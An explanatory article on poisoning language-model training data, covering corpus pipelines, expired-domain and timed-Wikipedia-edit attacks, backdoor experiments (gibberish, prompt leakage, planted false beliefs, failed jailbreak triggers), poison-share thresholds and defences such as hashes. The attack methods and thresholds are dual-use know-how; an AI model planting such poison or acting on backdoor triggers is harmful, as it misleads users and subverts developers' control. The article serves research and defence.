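# Data poisoning of web-scale training data: how much poisoned text it takes, and how n-gram frequency monitoring detects it

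## How web text becomes training data, and what poisoning means

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its developer adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well. This takes an enormous body of text, called the corpus, most of which comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting text in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. They say models are exposed to it because developers need so much text that they scrape it from a very wide range of sources, and an attacker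 might insert something into any of them.

### From web page to corpus

A gardening forum might have a thread about tomato blight with one question and six replies. The site's owner can write anything on that page, and so can anyone with an account. An outsider can influence a training corpus almost only by changing pages like this one, before any AI developer has seen the text.

Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to visit the page. The best-known public crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that releases a new archive about once a month. The August 2026 archive covers two weeks of crawling and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Each dated archive is a snapshot, and a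 developer can compare the text in one month's snapshot with the next.

Someone who posts a forum reply has little control over whether it becomes training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups that share this control: site owners decide whether strangers can write on a page, crawler operators decide what they capture, and model developers decide what survives cleaning. Somebody who plants text therefore can't be sure it will be included. The chance that text on a page ends up in the final corpus is its inclusion probability.

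Later changes to a web page don't affect a stored snapshot of it. But some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses and leave users to download the pages themselves, so whoever owns an address at the time of the download controls what the user receives. Vassilev and colleagues recommend a simple check: the publisher posts a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file), and the downloader compares it with the hash of the downloaded file.

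Companies usually keep secret how they process crawled text, but the Allen Institute for AI has published its whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. Software first strips out each page's code and layout, leaving the tomato thread as plain text. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines do not separate a page's main content from what visitors added to it, so they treat a stranger's reply the same as the owner's own words.

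The Olmo team then filtered the documents. They dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents with extreme length, many symbols, repetitive text or common spam phrases. A language classifier kept only English. Together, these filters cut the number of documents by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion. The language step alone removes much of any general crawl. Only about 40% of documents passed the English test used for *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset built from the remaining 60%.

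Deduplication comes next, because crawlers save the same page month after month and sites copy from each other. Removing exact copies cut the Olmo collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing long passages repeated across documents left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar reduction from removing exact copies, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

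The search for near-copies relies on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The phrase "tomato blight spreads quickly" contains three 2-grams ("tomato blight", "blight spreads" and "spreads quickly"), and a text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. Two pages that share most of their n-grams are probably versions of one page. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers used 5-grams to deduplicate each new monthly crawl, first within itself and then against everything they had already gathered. After the first step, each month is still a separate body of text whose n-grams can be counted. The second step removes whatever the month shared with earlier ones, so raw n-gram counts are no longer comparable from month to month.

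Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then left out low-scoring text and repeated the best up to seven times. They mixed the result with scientific PDFs, program code, mathematics and an encyclopedia slice. The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, and draws on 3.15 billion distinct web documents. That is about one in eighty of the documents the team began with, but a given page had better odds of being included, because many of the discarded documents were copies of pages that stayed in.

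Developers can inspect the data at each of these steps, but their filters are meant to remove junk and can let through a fluent, on-topic paragraph that contains a false claim. Graf and colleagues note that quality filters score whole documents and were not designed to find planted text. Vassilev and colleagues list filtering among the defences but add that detecting poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

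### Training in stages

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns of language and fact from the web-scale mix. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. It then went through a shorter stage, which the team calls midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text, followed by a stage on long documents. In post-training, the final stage, the developer uses far smaller, chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests.

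Outsiders can still have some influence after pretraining. The Olmo midtraining mix includes 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions that another model wrote from Reddit posts, along with 22.4 billion tokens of high-scoring Common Crawl pages, so public text can enter training again at this stage. For post-training, developers often collect examples and ratings from large numbers of human participants, and Vassilev and colleagues count this among the places where poisoning can happen. Most of the unread text is still in pretraining, which is where snapshots and comparisons between them apply.

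### What a poisoner might want

Poisoned text is text that someone has placed in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. This definition depends on intent, which no filter can determine from the page alone. Three aims recur in the research.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer English questions in English unless the prompt contains a certain odd phrase, which makes it answer in German. Researchers use this backdoor because it is harmless, but one that switched off a model's refusals could be harmful.

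Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The planted text favours a claim or product, and training on it makes the model's answers favour it too, for every user who asks. Graf and colleagues test this with pairs of rivals, such as Citroën and Renault. They train a model on text that praises Citroën, then check whether it assigns a higher probability to pro-Citroën answers than to the same answers with the names swapped.

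The last aim is a general loss of quality. An attacker might fill thousands of sites with garbled, machine-made articles so that the next model trained on web text writes worse and gets more facts wrong on every subject. These aims overlap slightly. For instance, Graf and colleagues count a model that produces nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up as degraded quality, but under the definitions here it has a backdoor because the phrase acts as a trigger.

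The aims of poisoning differ most in how easy their effects are to notice after training. Ordinary tests should reveal a broad loss of quality. A slanted belief shows up if a tester asks about the affected product. A backdoor can pass every routine evaluation because the testers never type the trigger. This is the main reason to look for poisoned text in the corpus before training instead of examining the model afterwards.

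### Two ways to measure an effect

Backdoor attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the percentage of outputs that show the planted behaviour when the input contains the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for the English-to-German backdoor, along with two other measures. Clean accuracy is the percentage of outputs that stay in English when the input has no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage when the input contains a lookalike of the trigger. These are needed because a model that answered everything in German would have an attack success rate of 100%, even though the attack would be easy to notice.

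Where the planted behaviour is gibberish, perplexity does the measuring. It expresses how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ).

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four options. Sensible prose has low perplexity and random tokens have very high perplexity, so if the perplexity of a model's output jumps when the trigger is present, that indicates the backdoor works.

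### Poisoned share and poisoned count

There are two ways to state how much poisoned text a corpus contains, and much of the disagreement over how serious the threat is comes down to which one matters. The poisoned share is poisoned text as a fraction of the corpus. The poisoned count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or tokens. The conversion is simple:

token share = poisoned documents × their average length in tokens ÷ tokens in the corpus.

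A hypothetical corpus has 100 billion tokens in 100 million documents, an average of 1,000 tokens each. An attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents into it, averaging 500 tokens each. Together they contain 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the corpus. The developer then doubles the corpus with clean text of the same kind, and the attacker adds nothing more.

| Corpus | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
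|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, 100 million documents | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |
| 200 billion tokens, 200 million documents | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.00025% | 0.0005% |

The share halves and the count stands still. To get back to the old share, the poisoner would have to place another 1,000 documents.

The table also shows why a percentage is ambiguous unless it is labeled as a share of documents or of tokens. The poisoned documents are half as long as the average document, so their share of documents is twice their share of tokens. The two shares also differ in real corpora. In the pool from which Ettinger and colleagues drew the Olmo 3 mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up about 0.067% of documents but 0.04% of tokens.

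### Why corpora grow with models

A common rule of thumb for the size of a corpus is about 20 training tokens per model parameter. It comes from a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, summarises their finding that model size and training text should grow together, with twice the tokens for twice the parameters. Researchers call a corpus that follows the rule "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to it, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

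The constant ratio comes out of a short calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss L, the model's average prediction error, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the error that no amount of either can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The computing cost is roughly proportional to N × D. Minimising L at a fixed cost gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents turn out nearly equal, and if α = β the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), in which the budget no longer appears. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 as values that recover the familiar ratio, and indeed 2.85^(1/0.35) is about 20.

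The optimal number of tokens per parameter is approximate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds an optimum of 10 to 12 on its own data. Many developers also train far past the optimum because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. Experiments on Chinchilla-optimal corpora therefore mix the poison with less clean text, relative to model size, than many released models are trained on.

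Suppose an attack must poison 0.1% of all training tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens, so the attacker must supply 140 million of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the attacker must supply 1.4 billion tokens, or 2.8 million documents of 500 tokens each. Larger models would then be safer because poisoning them would take more text. They would lose that protection if an attack needed only a fixed number of documents, and Souly and colleagues report backdoors from 250 documents in models of very different sizes.

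How much poisoned text does an attack need, is that amount a share of the training data or a fixed count, and would anyone notice it? A thousand new documents that all contain the same unusual phrase add at least a thousand occurrences of its n-grams to a snapshot. If someone is monitoring the counts, that increase is hard to miss when the previous snapshot had ten occurrences, but it could be lost in normal month-to-month variation when the previous snapshot had ten million.

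## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits: what share an outsider could control

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get anything into a real dataset, and at what price. They found two ways, buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits. Without poisoning any data, they estimated how much of a dataset an attacker could control through each. Their measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and a 2024 revision of the paper reports which dataset publishers had added protection by then.

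### Buying addresses on a published list

Some datasets are too large, or raise too many legal problems, to distribute as files. LAION-5B, which has five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules limit who may redistribute the images. Its publisher therefore releases a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites.

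Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between the dataset publisher's visit to a URL and the user's. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and change what its URLs return. The dataset's list keeps the original captions, so the buyer controls only the image in each pair.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets someone could control by buying expired domains. Three of the datasets contain faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven contain captioned images. The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling, excluding those held by resellers, and calculated how many images a buyer could control by spending 1,000 dollars on the domains with the lowest price per image.

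| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Cryptographic hashes by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added, optional |
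| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already had them |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already had them |

Older lists contain more expired domains, but even a new list contains some. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day a buyer could have controlled 0.1% of it for under 1,000 dollars. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains collected early had expired by the release.

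Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by spending 60 dollars a year on expired domains. That is about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second. They chose 0.01% because earlier poisoning experiments on models trained on captioned images had succeeded at about that share.

Buying expired domains matters only if people still download the dataset's images from them. To check, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged every request for a year, returning only an error message. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, mostly from ordinary crawlers and stray visitors. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six domains and at least half of its requests there were for those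 images. For CC-3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 visitors a month to 64. Even with these criteria, the team counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

They also tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of 20 targets, they replaced 1,000 images with copies of a chosen picture, then trained a model that matches images with text. Ten of the attacks aimed to make the model mislabel the picture, and 60% of these succeeded. The other ten aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene, and 90% succeeded. Each attack used about 0.00025% of the images, far less than an attacker could have controlled for 60 dollars.

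The researchers found no sign that anyone had already carried out this attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every request.

These are all shares of images. Text corpora are more often distributed as files, so buying a lapsed domain after a text snapshot is complete doesn't change the snapshot. In the second attack, the attacker edits the page before the snapshot is taken, so the copy includes the edit.

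### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead offers snapshots, or dumps. When Carlini and colleagues studied these dumps, Wikipedia's software copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can vandalise an article, and editors often undo the damage within minutes. But if the software copies the article before they do, the snapshot keeps the bad edit permanently, and developers train on the snapshot. The researchers call an attack that exploits this timing frontrunning poisoning.

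An edit made at a random moment would rarely coincide with the copy. But the software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace over nearly a day, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They checked the predictions against Wikipedia's public edit history, which shows the last edit included in a snapshot and the first one left out. The article was copied between those two edits, and neighbouring articles narrow the interval further.

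They also needed to know how long a bad edit survives. Deliberate vandalism would have been unethical, so they studied existing edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversals by the words editors use in their comments. They assumed that each reversal undid the edit just before it, which tends to make survival times look too short. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

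Putting the two parts together gives the share of articles whose poisoned version would reach the snapshot:

share = average over all articles of [1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0] × [1 − chance that editors undo it before the copy].

An edit has to be made before the article is copied into the snapshot, but late enough that editors don't have time to remove it first. To be strict, the researchers counted an edit only if it came before the earliest moment the software might have copied the article and survived until the latest such moment. By this measure, the share an outsider could control with the best timing was 6.5%.

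The 6.5% figure is a success rate for one attempt per article. To poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit all of its millions of articles in about a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would probably prevent that. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could try each more than once, and the calculation leaves out bad edits that no editor noticed.

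The same method gave higher rates for 22 of 35 other language editions. Rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### How much of a corpus is 6.5% of Wikipedia?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used the Wikipedia estimate to argue that an outsider could realistically poison 0.1% of a corpus, the main share they tested. Their corpus was a sample of Dolma, the open dataset used to train the first OLMo models. They wrote that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of it, multiplied this by the 6.5% estimate, and concluded that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the data.

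Dolma's published composition doesn't support the 4.3%. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of a total of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. The 4.3% is most likely a mistake for 4.3 billion tokens. With the correct share, an outsider could control about 0.009% of the corpus through timed Wikipedia edits, a thirtieth of the figure that Zhang and colleagues give.

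Using another release of Dolma doesn't fix the estimate. The data sheet for the first version (Allen Institute for AI, 2023) lists 3.6 billion encyclopedia tokens out of 3,084 billion. In version 1.7, from April 2024, the developers cut the total and used Wikipedia twice. The figures on the dataset's page (Allen Institute for AI, *Dolma*, 2023) work out to 7.4 billion tokens out of 1,715 billion. The table below applies the 6.5% to both versions and to some other corpora. The shares for BERT, an early language model, and the Pile, an older open corpus, come from Carlini and colleagues.

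| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's training text | over 75% of words | about 4.9% |
| Dolma, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | 4.3% | 0.28% (given as 0.27%) |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Dolma 1.7 (April 2024) | 0.43% of tokens | 0.028% |
| Dolma 1.6 (January 2024) | 0.14% of tokens | 0.009% |
| Dolma 1 (August 2023) | 0.12% of tokens | 0.008% |
| Pool for Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.04% of tokens | 0.003% |

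Even the corrected figures are high estimates, because they assume that someone tries to poison every article, as explained above, and they treat 6.5% of articles as 6.5% of tokens. Carlini and colleagues counted documents, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the same number as a share of Wikipedia's tokens. The two shares are equal only if the poisoned articles are of average length and the planted text replaces each article completely. An attacker who adds one false paragraph to a long article poisons only a small part of its tokens.

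Zhang and colleagues note that the share could be larger if Dolma's web pages contain further copies of the articles. But filling 4.3% of Dolma 1.6 would take about 132 billion tokens, or roughly thirty copies of Wikipedia. A copy crawled on another day would also usually lack an edit that was live for only an hour or two.

Tampering with Wikipedia alone would therefore poison well under 0.1% of the tokens in any version of Dolma. It could still exceed 0.001%, the lowest share at which Zhang and colleagues saw one of their attacks survive post-training. Wikipedia grows far more slowly than training corpora, so its share tends to fall as developers collect more text.

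The risk looks greater when measured in documents. Dolma 1.6 has 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5% of those is about 400,000. An attacker is unlikely to get that many bad edits into a snapshot, but Souly and colleagues report planting a backdoor with 250 documents, less than a thousandth of that number.

### Two defences and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues propose defending against split-view poisoning with the hash check that Vassilev and colleagues also recommend. Each file on the list has its own hash, and the user's software discards any file that doesn't match. A buyer of a lapsed domain can't produce a different image with the same hash, so the attack fails.

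The check also rejects harmless changes. Websites often resize and recompress their pictures, and any such change gives a new hash. The researchers compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A user who insisted on exact matches would lose two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays about the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of it, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

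Six of the ten datasets had adopted cryptographic hashes by the 2024 revision. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Hashes protect users only if the download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but nearly all of the popular scripts for downloading those datasets ignored them. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional because many users would rather keep the images that fail it.

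The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more, MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, had been released without hashes since they first posted their findings. Their account of how datasets are released is convincing, though the reviewers are right that the remedy was already well known.

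For Wikipedia the proposed defences concern timing. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when a given article's turn will come and has to keep the bad edit live for much longer. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the protected share of articles is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%.

This adds little time, since the copying already takes most of a day. But it depends on the attacker not restoring the edit from another account after editors remove it.

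The other option is to hold each copied article for a while and apply any corrections trusted editors make before releasing the snapshot. In the reversal data, editors had undone half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as a five-minute one. The snapshot would be slightly older, and its producers would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Neither measure helps much with rarely visited articles, small language editions or false statements that look plausible to an editor.

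Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues report no resulting change to the way Wikimedia makes snapshots.

### Why a hash cannot vouch for a fresh crawl

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, but not that the file was clean at that time. If an attacker already owned the domain when the publisher visited it, the poisoned version will pass the check. Hashes still help a great deal for a fixed list, because they expose any file changed by someone who bought a domain after reading the list.

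A new crawl has no such list. About a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive came from new addresses, so they had no earlier copy to compare with. For the rest, a changed hash is little evidence of poisoning, because a forum thread's hash changes with every reply and a newspaper front page's changes several times a day. A developer who rejected every changed page would be left with the part of the web that never gets updated. Publishing a hash of the finished archive ensures that every user downloads the same text, including any poisoned text.

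Delays are no easier to apply to the open web. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original version and no editors who review changes. They suggest that developers could accept content only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This rule would also discard true information that only one site has published, and it would offer less protection where an attacker can post the same claim through comment forms on other people's sites.

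## Experiments that fixed the poisoned share: 0.1% of tokens and below

Two groups of researchers tested whether an outsider who adds only a little text to a corpus can change the model trained on it. They chose a poisoned share in advance and trained models on text that contained it. Zhang and colleagues tested shares from 0.1% of tokens down to 0.0001%. Alber, Yang and colleagues, in the *Nature Medicine* paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), replaced 0.001% of the tokens with false medical claims. Both groups found an effect at 0.001%, which is one token in 100,000.

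### How Zhang and colleagues trained their models

The team used the published code for the first OLMo models to train models of five sizes from scratch, with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma. At the main share of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poisoned. The researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, because an attacker who posts text on the web can't choose when it appears in training.

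A full OLMo run is about twenty times as long, so these models were weaker than the originals. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, while the original of the same size averaged 63%.

Zhang and colleagues added the poison to text that Dolma's filters had already cleaned, so the 0.1% is a share of the text the models trained on. Someone publishing poisoned text on the web would have to post more than that to reach the same share, because some of it would be left out of the training data.

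The imagined attacker knew nothing about the model's design and could not influence post-training. Since most people use language models as chatbots, the poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. None of them used the conversation format that the models later learned in post-training, so if an attack still worked after that training, the model had carried the behaviour over from one format to another.

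Post-training had two steps, both on clean data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations with good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one people preferred. The team used one dataset for helpfulness and another for safety, and removed unsafe examples from the safety dataset. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot's behaviour still differed measurably from that of an unpoisoned one.

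### Three of the four attacks survived post-training

The researchers tested four aims separately, each at 0.1% of tokens.

| Aim | Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answers with gibberish | Yes | Survived, with up to 100% of answers gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeats the text of its prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
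| Belief manipulation | Favours a product or a false fact | No | Survived for both products and facts |
| Jailbreaking | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

To test the denial-of-service attack, the team gave each chatbot ordinary instructions followed by the trigger. They scored the answers with another model, Llama 3 8B, and counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means Llama assigned its tokens a typical probability below 1%. With the trigger, some poisoned models produced gibberish every time. Without it, their answers were as fluent as those of unpoisoned models, and the team found no significant difference on the eight standard tests.

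Context extraction could expose private information. A company that builds a chatbot often puts confidential instructions in the prompt, where users can't see them. To measure how much the model gave away, the researchers computed

leakage = length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and answer ÷ length of the prompt.

A common subsequence is a sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. A leakage of 1 means the whole prompt appeared in the answer. Each prompt's score is the highest leakage in ten attempts, since a real attacker can also try again.

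Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a handwritten attack on unpoisoned models, which is a harder standard to beat than no attack. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the handwritten attack in the 604-million-parameter model, but more in larger models. They suggest that larger models may pick up planted patterns more readily, but they saw no clear effect of size for the other aims. Their comparison of sizes is also hard to interpret because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest.

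### Planted beliefs

To test belief manipulation, the team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They picked which product to favour at random, and for the factual comparisons they always favoured the false answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. For each pair they prepared 50 questions, using 40 for training and 10 for testing. On the test questions, poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did. One poisoned 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

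This result relies on the same name-swap comparison that Graf and colleagues use, which is a fairly lenient measure. If the planted answer has a probability of 0.0012 and the swapped one 0.0010, the attack counts as a success, although a user would almost never see either sentence. The test measures which way the poison pushed the model, but not how often a customer asking about printers would get the planted recommendation.

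Instilling each belief also seems to have taken far less than 0.1% of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Four of the settings were for denial of service, which they tested at four shares. The other three aims had one setting each, so a single model apparently received all 100 false or slanted beliefs. If they divided the poison evenly, each belief got 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus.

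The poison must have been very repetitive, though. With 40 training questions for each of 100 pairs, only 4,000 distinct exchanges filled 100 million tokens, or 25,000 tokens each. A 50-token exchange would have to appear about 500 times. Deduplication like the Olmo 3 team's would probably remove much of that repetition, even if the exchanges appeared in several formats. Zhang and colleagues argue that belief manipulation would get past most filters because the poisoned text is ordinary English. That may be true of filters that judge each document alone, but it is less convincing for a pipeline that compares documents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any filters, and they recommend that others do.

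### Why the jailbreak failed

Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The team added the trigger to harmful requests from a public test set and used an automatic safety classifier to judge the answers. Poisoned chatbots gave about as many unsafe answers as unpoisoned chatbots did.

The simplest explanation is that safety training erased the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where safety training failed to remove backdoors. But they installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of poisoned data, so their models may have learned the behaviour much more thoroughly.

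Another possibility is that the models in the pretraining experiment never properly learned to comply. The trigger still changed their behaviour, but it often made them produce rambling, incoherent text. Even before post-training, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model gave a muddled reply to a request about smuggling drugs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had too little training to learn something as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, the attack's failure is weak evidence that a stronger model would resist it.

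The other attacks gave clearer results before post-training. The largest model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly and wrote a persuasive paragraph recommending HP printers over Epson, but these are single examples. Because most of the attacks target conversations, the team measured success rates only after post-training, so their results don't show how much post-training weakened each attack.

### Lowering the share to one token in a million

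Training a model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers looked for the minimum poisoned share for only denial of service, their most effective attack. They cut the share by a factor of ten each time.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens in 100 billion | Denial of service after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% gibberish |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every model size |
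| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

For a corpus of this size, the minimum therefore lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. The tested shares were too far apart to narrow that range. Each combination of share and model size also had only one pretraining run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. A fluke is less likely at 0.01%, where the attack worked about as well as it did with ten times the poison, because the results agreed across five model sizes.

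The 0.001% figure applies only to a backdoor that produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested context extraction and belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so the minimum for those aims could be much lower. The jailbreak might need more than 0.1%, or a more capable model.

Gibberish is also the easiest of these poisons to notice. A filter that discards text with very high perplexity could catch it, as the researchers acknowledge, though that would depend on where the text appeared and what surrounded it. So although the gibberish attack had the lowest known threshold in this experiment, it may be one of the harder ones to get through a real pipeline.

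Zhang and colleagues trained their models for only 5% of a full run, so they proposed that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in full-sized models. Outside researchers could then study when backdoors survive and test methods for detecting them. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports such an experiment. The developers planted harmless triggers that make a model switch languages, and each poisoned sample appeared only once in training. The triggers still had a high success rate after training on trillions of tokens. This makes it less likely that the backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment survived only because training was so short.

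### False medical claims at 0.001%

Alber and colleagues tested belief manipulation in medicine because patients may have no way to recognise bad medical advice, whereas gibberish is obvious. They worked with the Pile, which contains PubMed's biomedical literature alongside web text. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in it came from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of obstacles to using language models in hospitals.

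The team used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The articles covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery, TechSpot reports. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, gives the example of an invented study claiming that surgeons could safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

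In the best-known test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles averaging 500 tokens each. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than an unpoisoned one when given prompts meant to bring out harmful answers.

The 4.8% increase is small, and it is unclear whether it is relative or in percentage points. If an unpoisoned model gave harmful answers to 20% of such prompts, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise the rate to about 21%, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 24.8%. Either increase would matter in a system that answers millions of medical questions, though both are much smaller than the effect of the denial-of-service backdoor, which at its strongest worked on every prompt. But the medical poison needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about vaccines.

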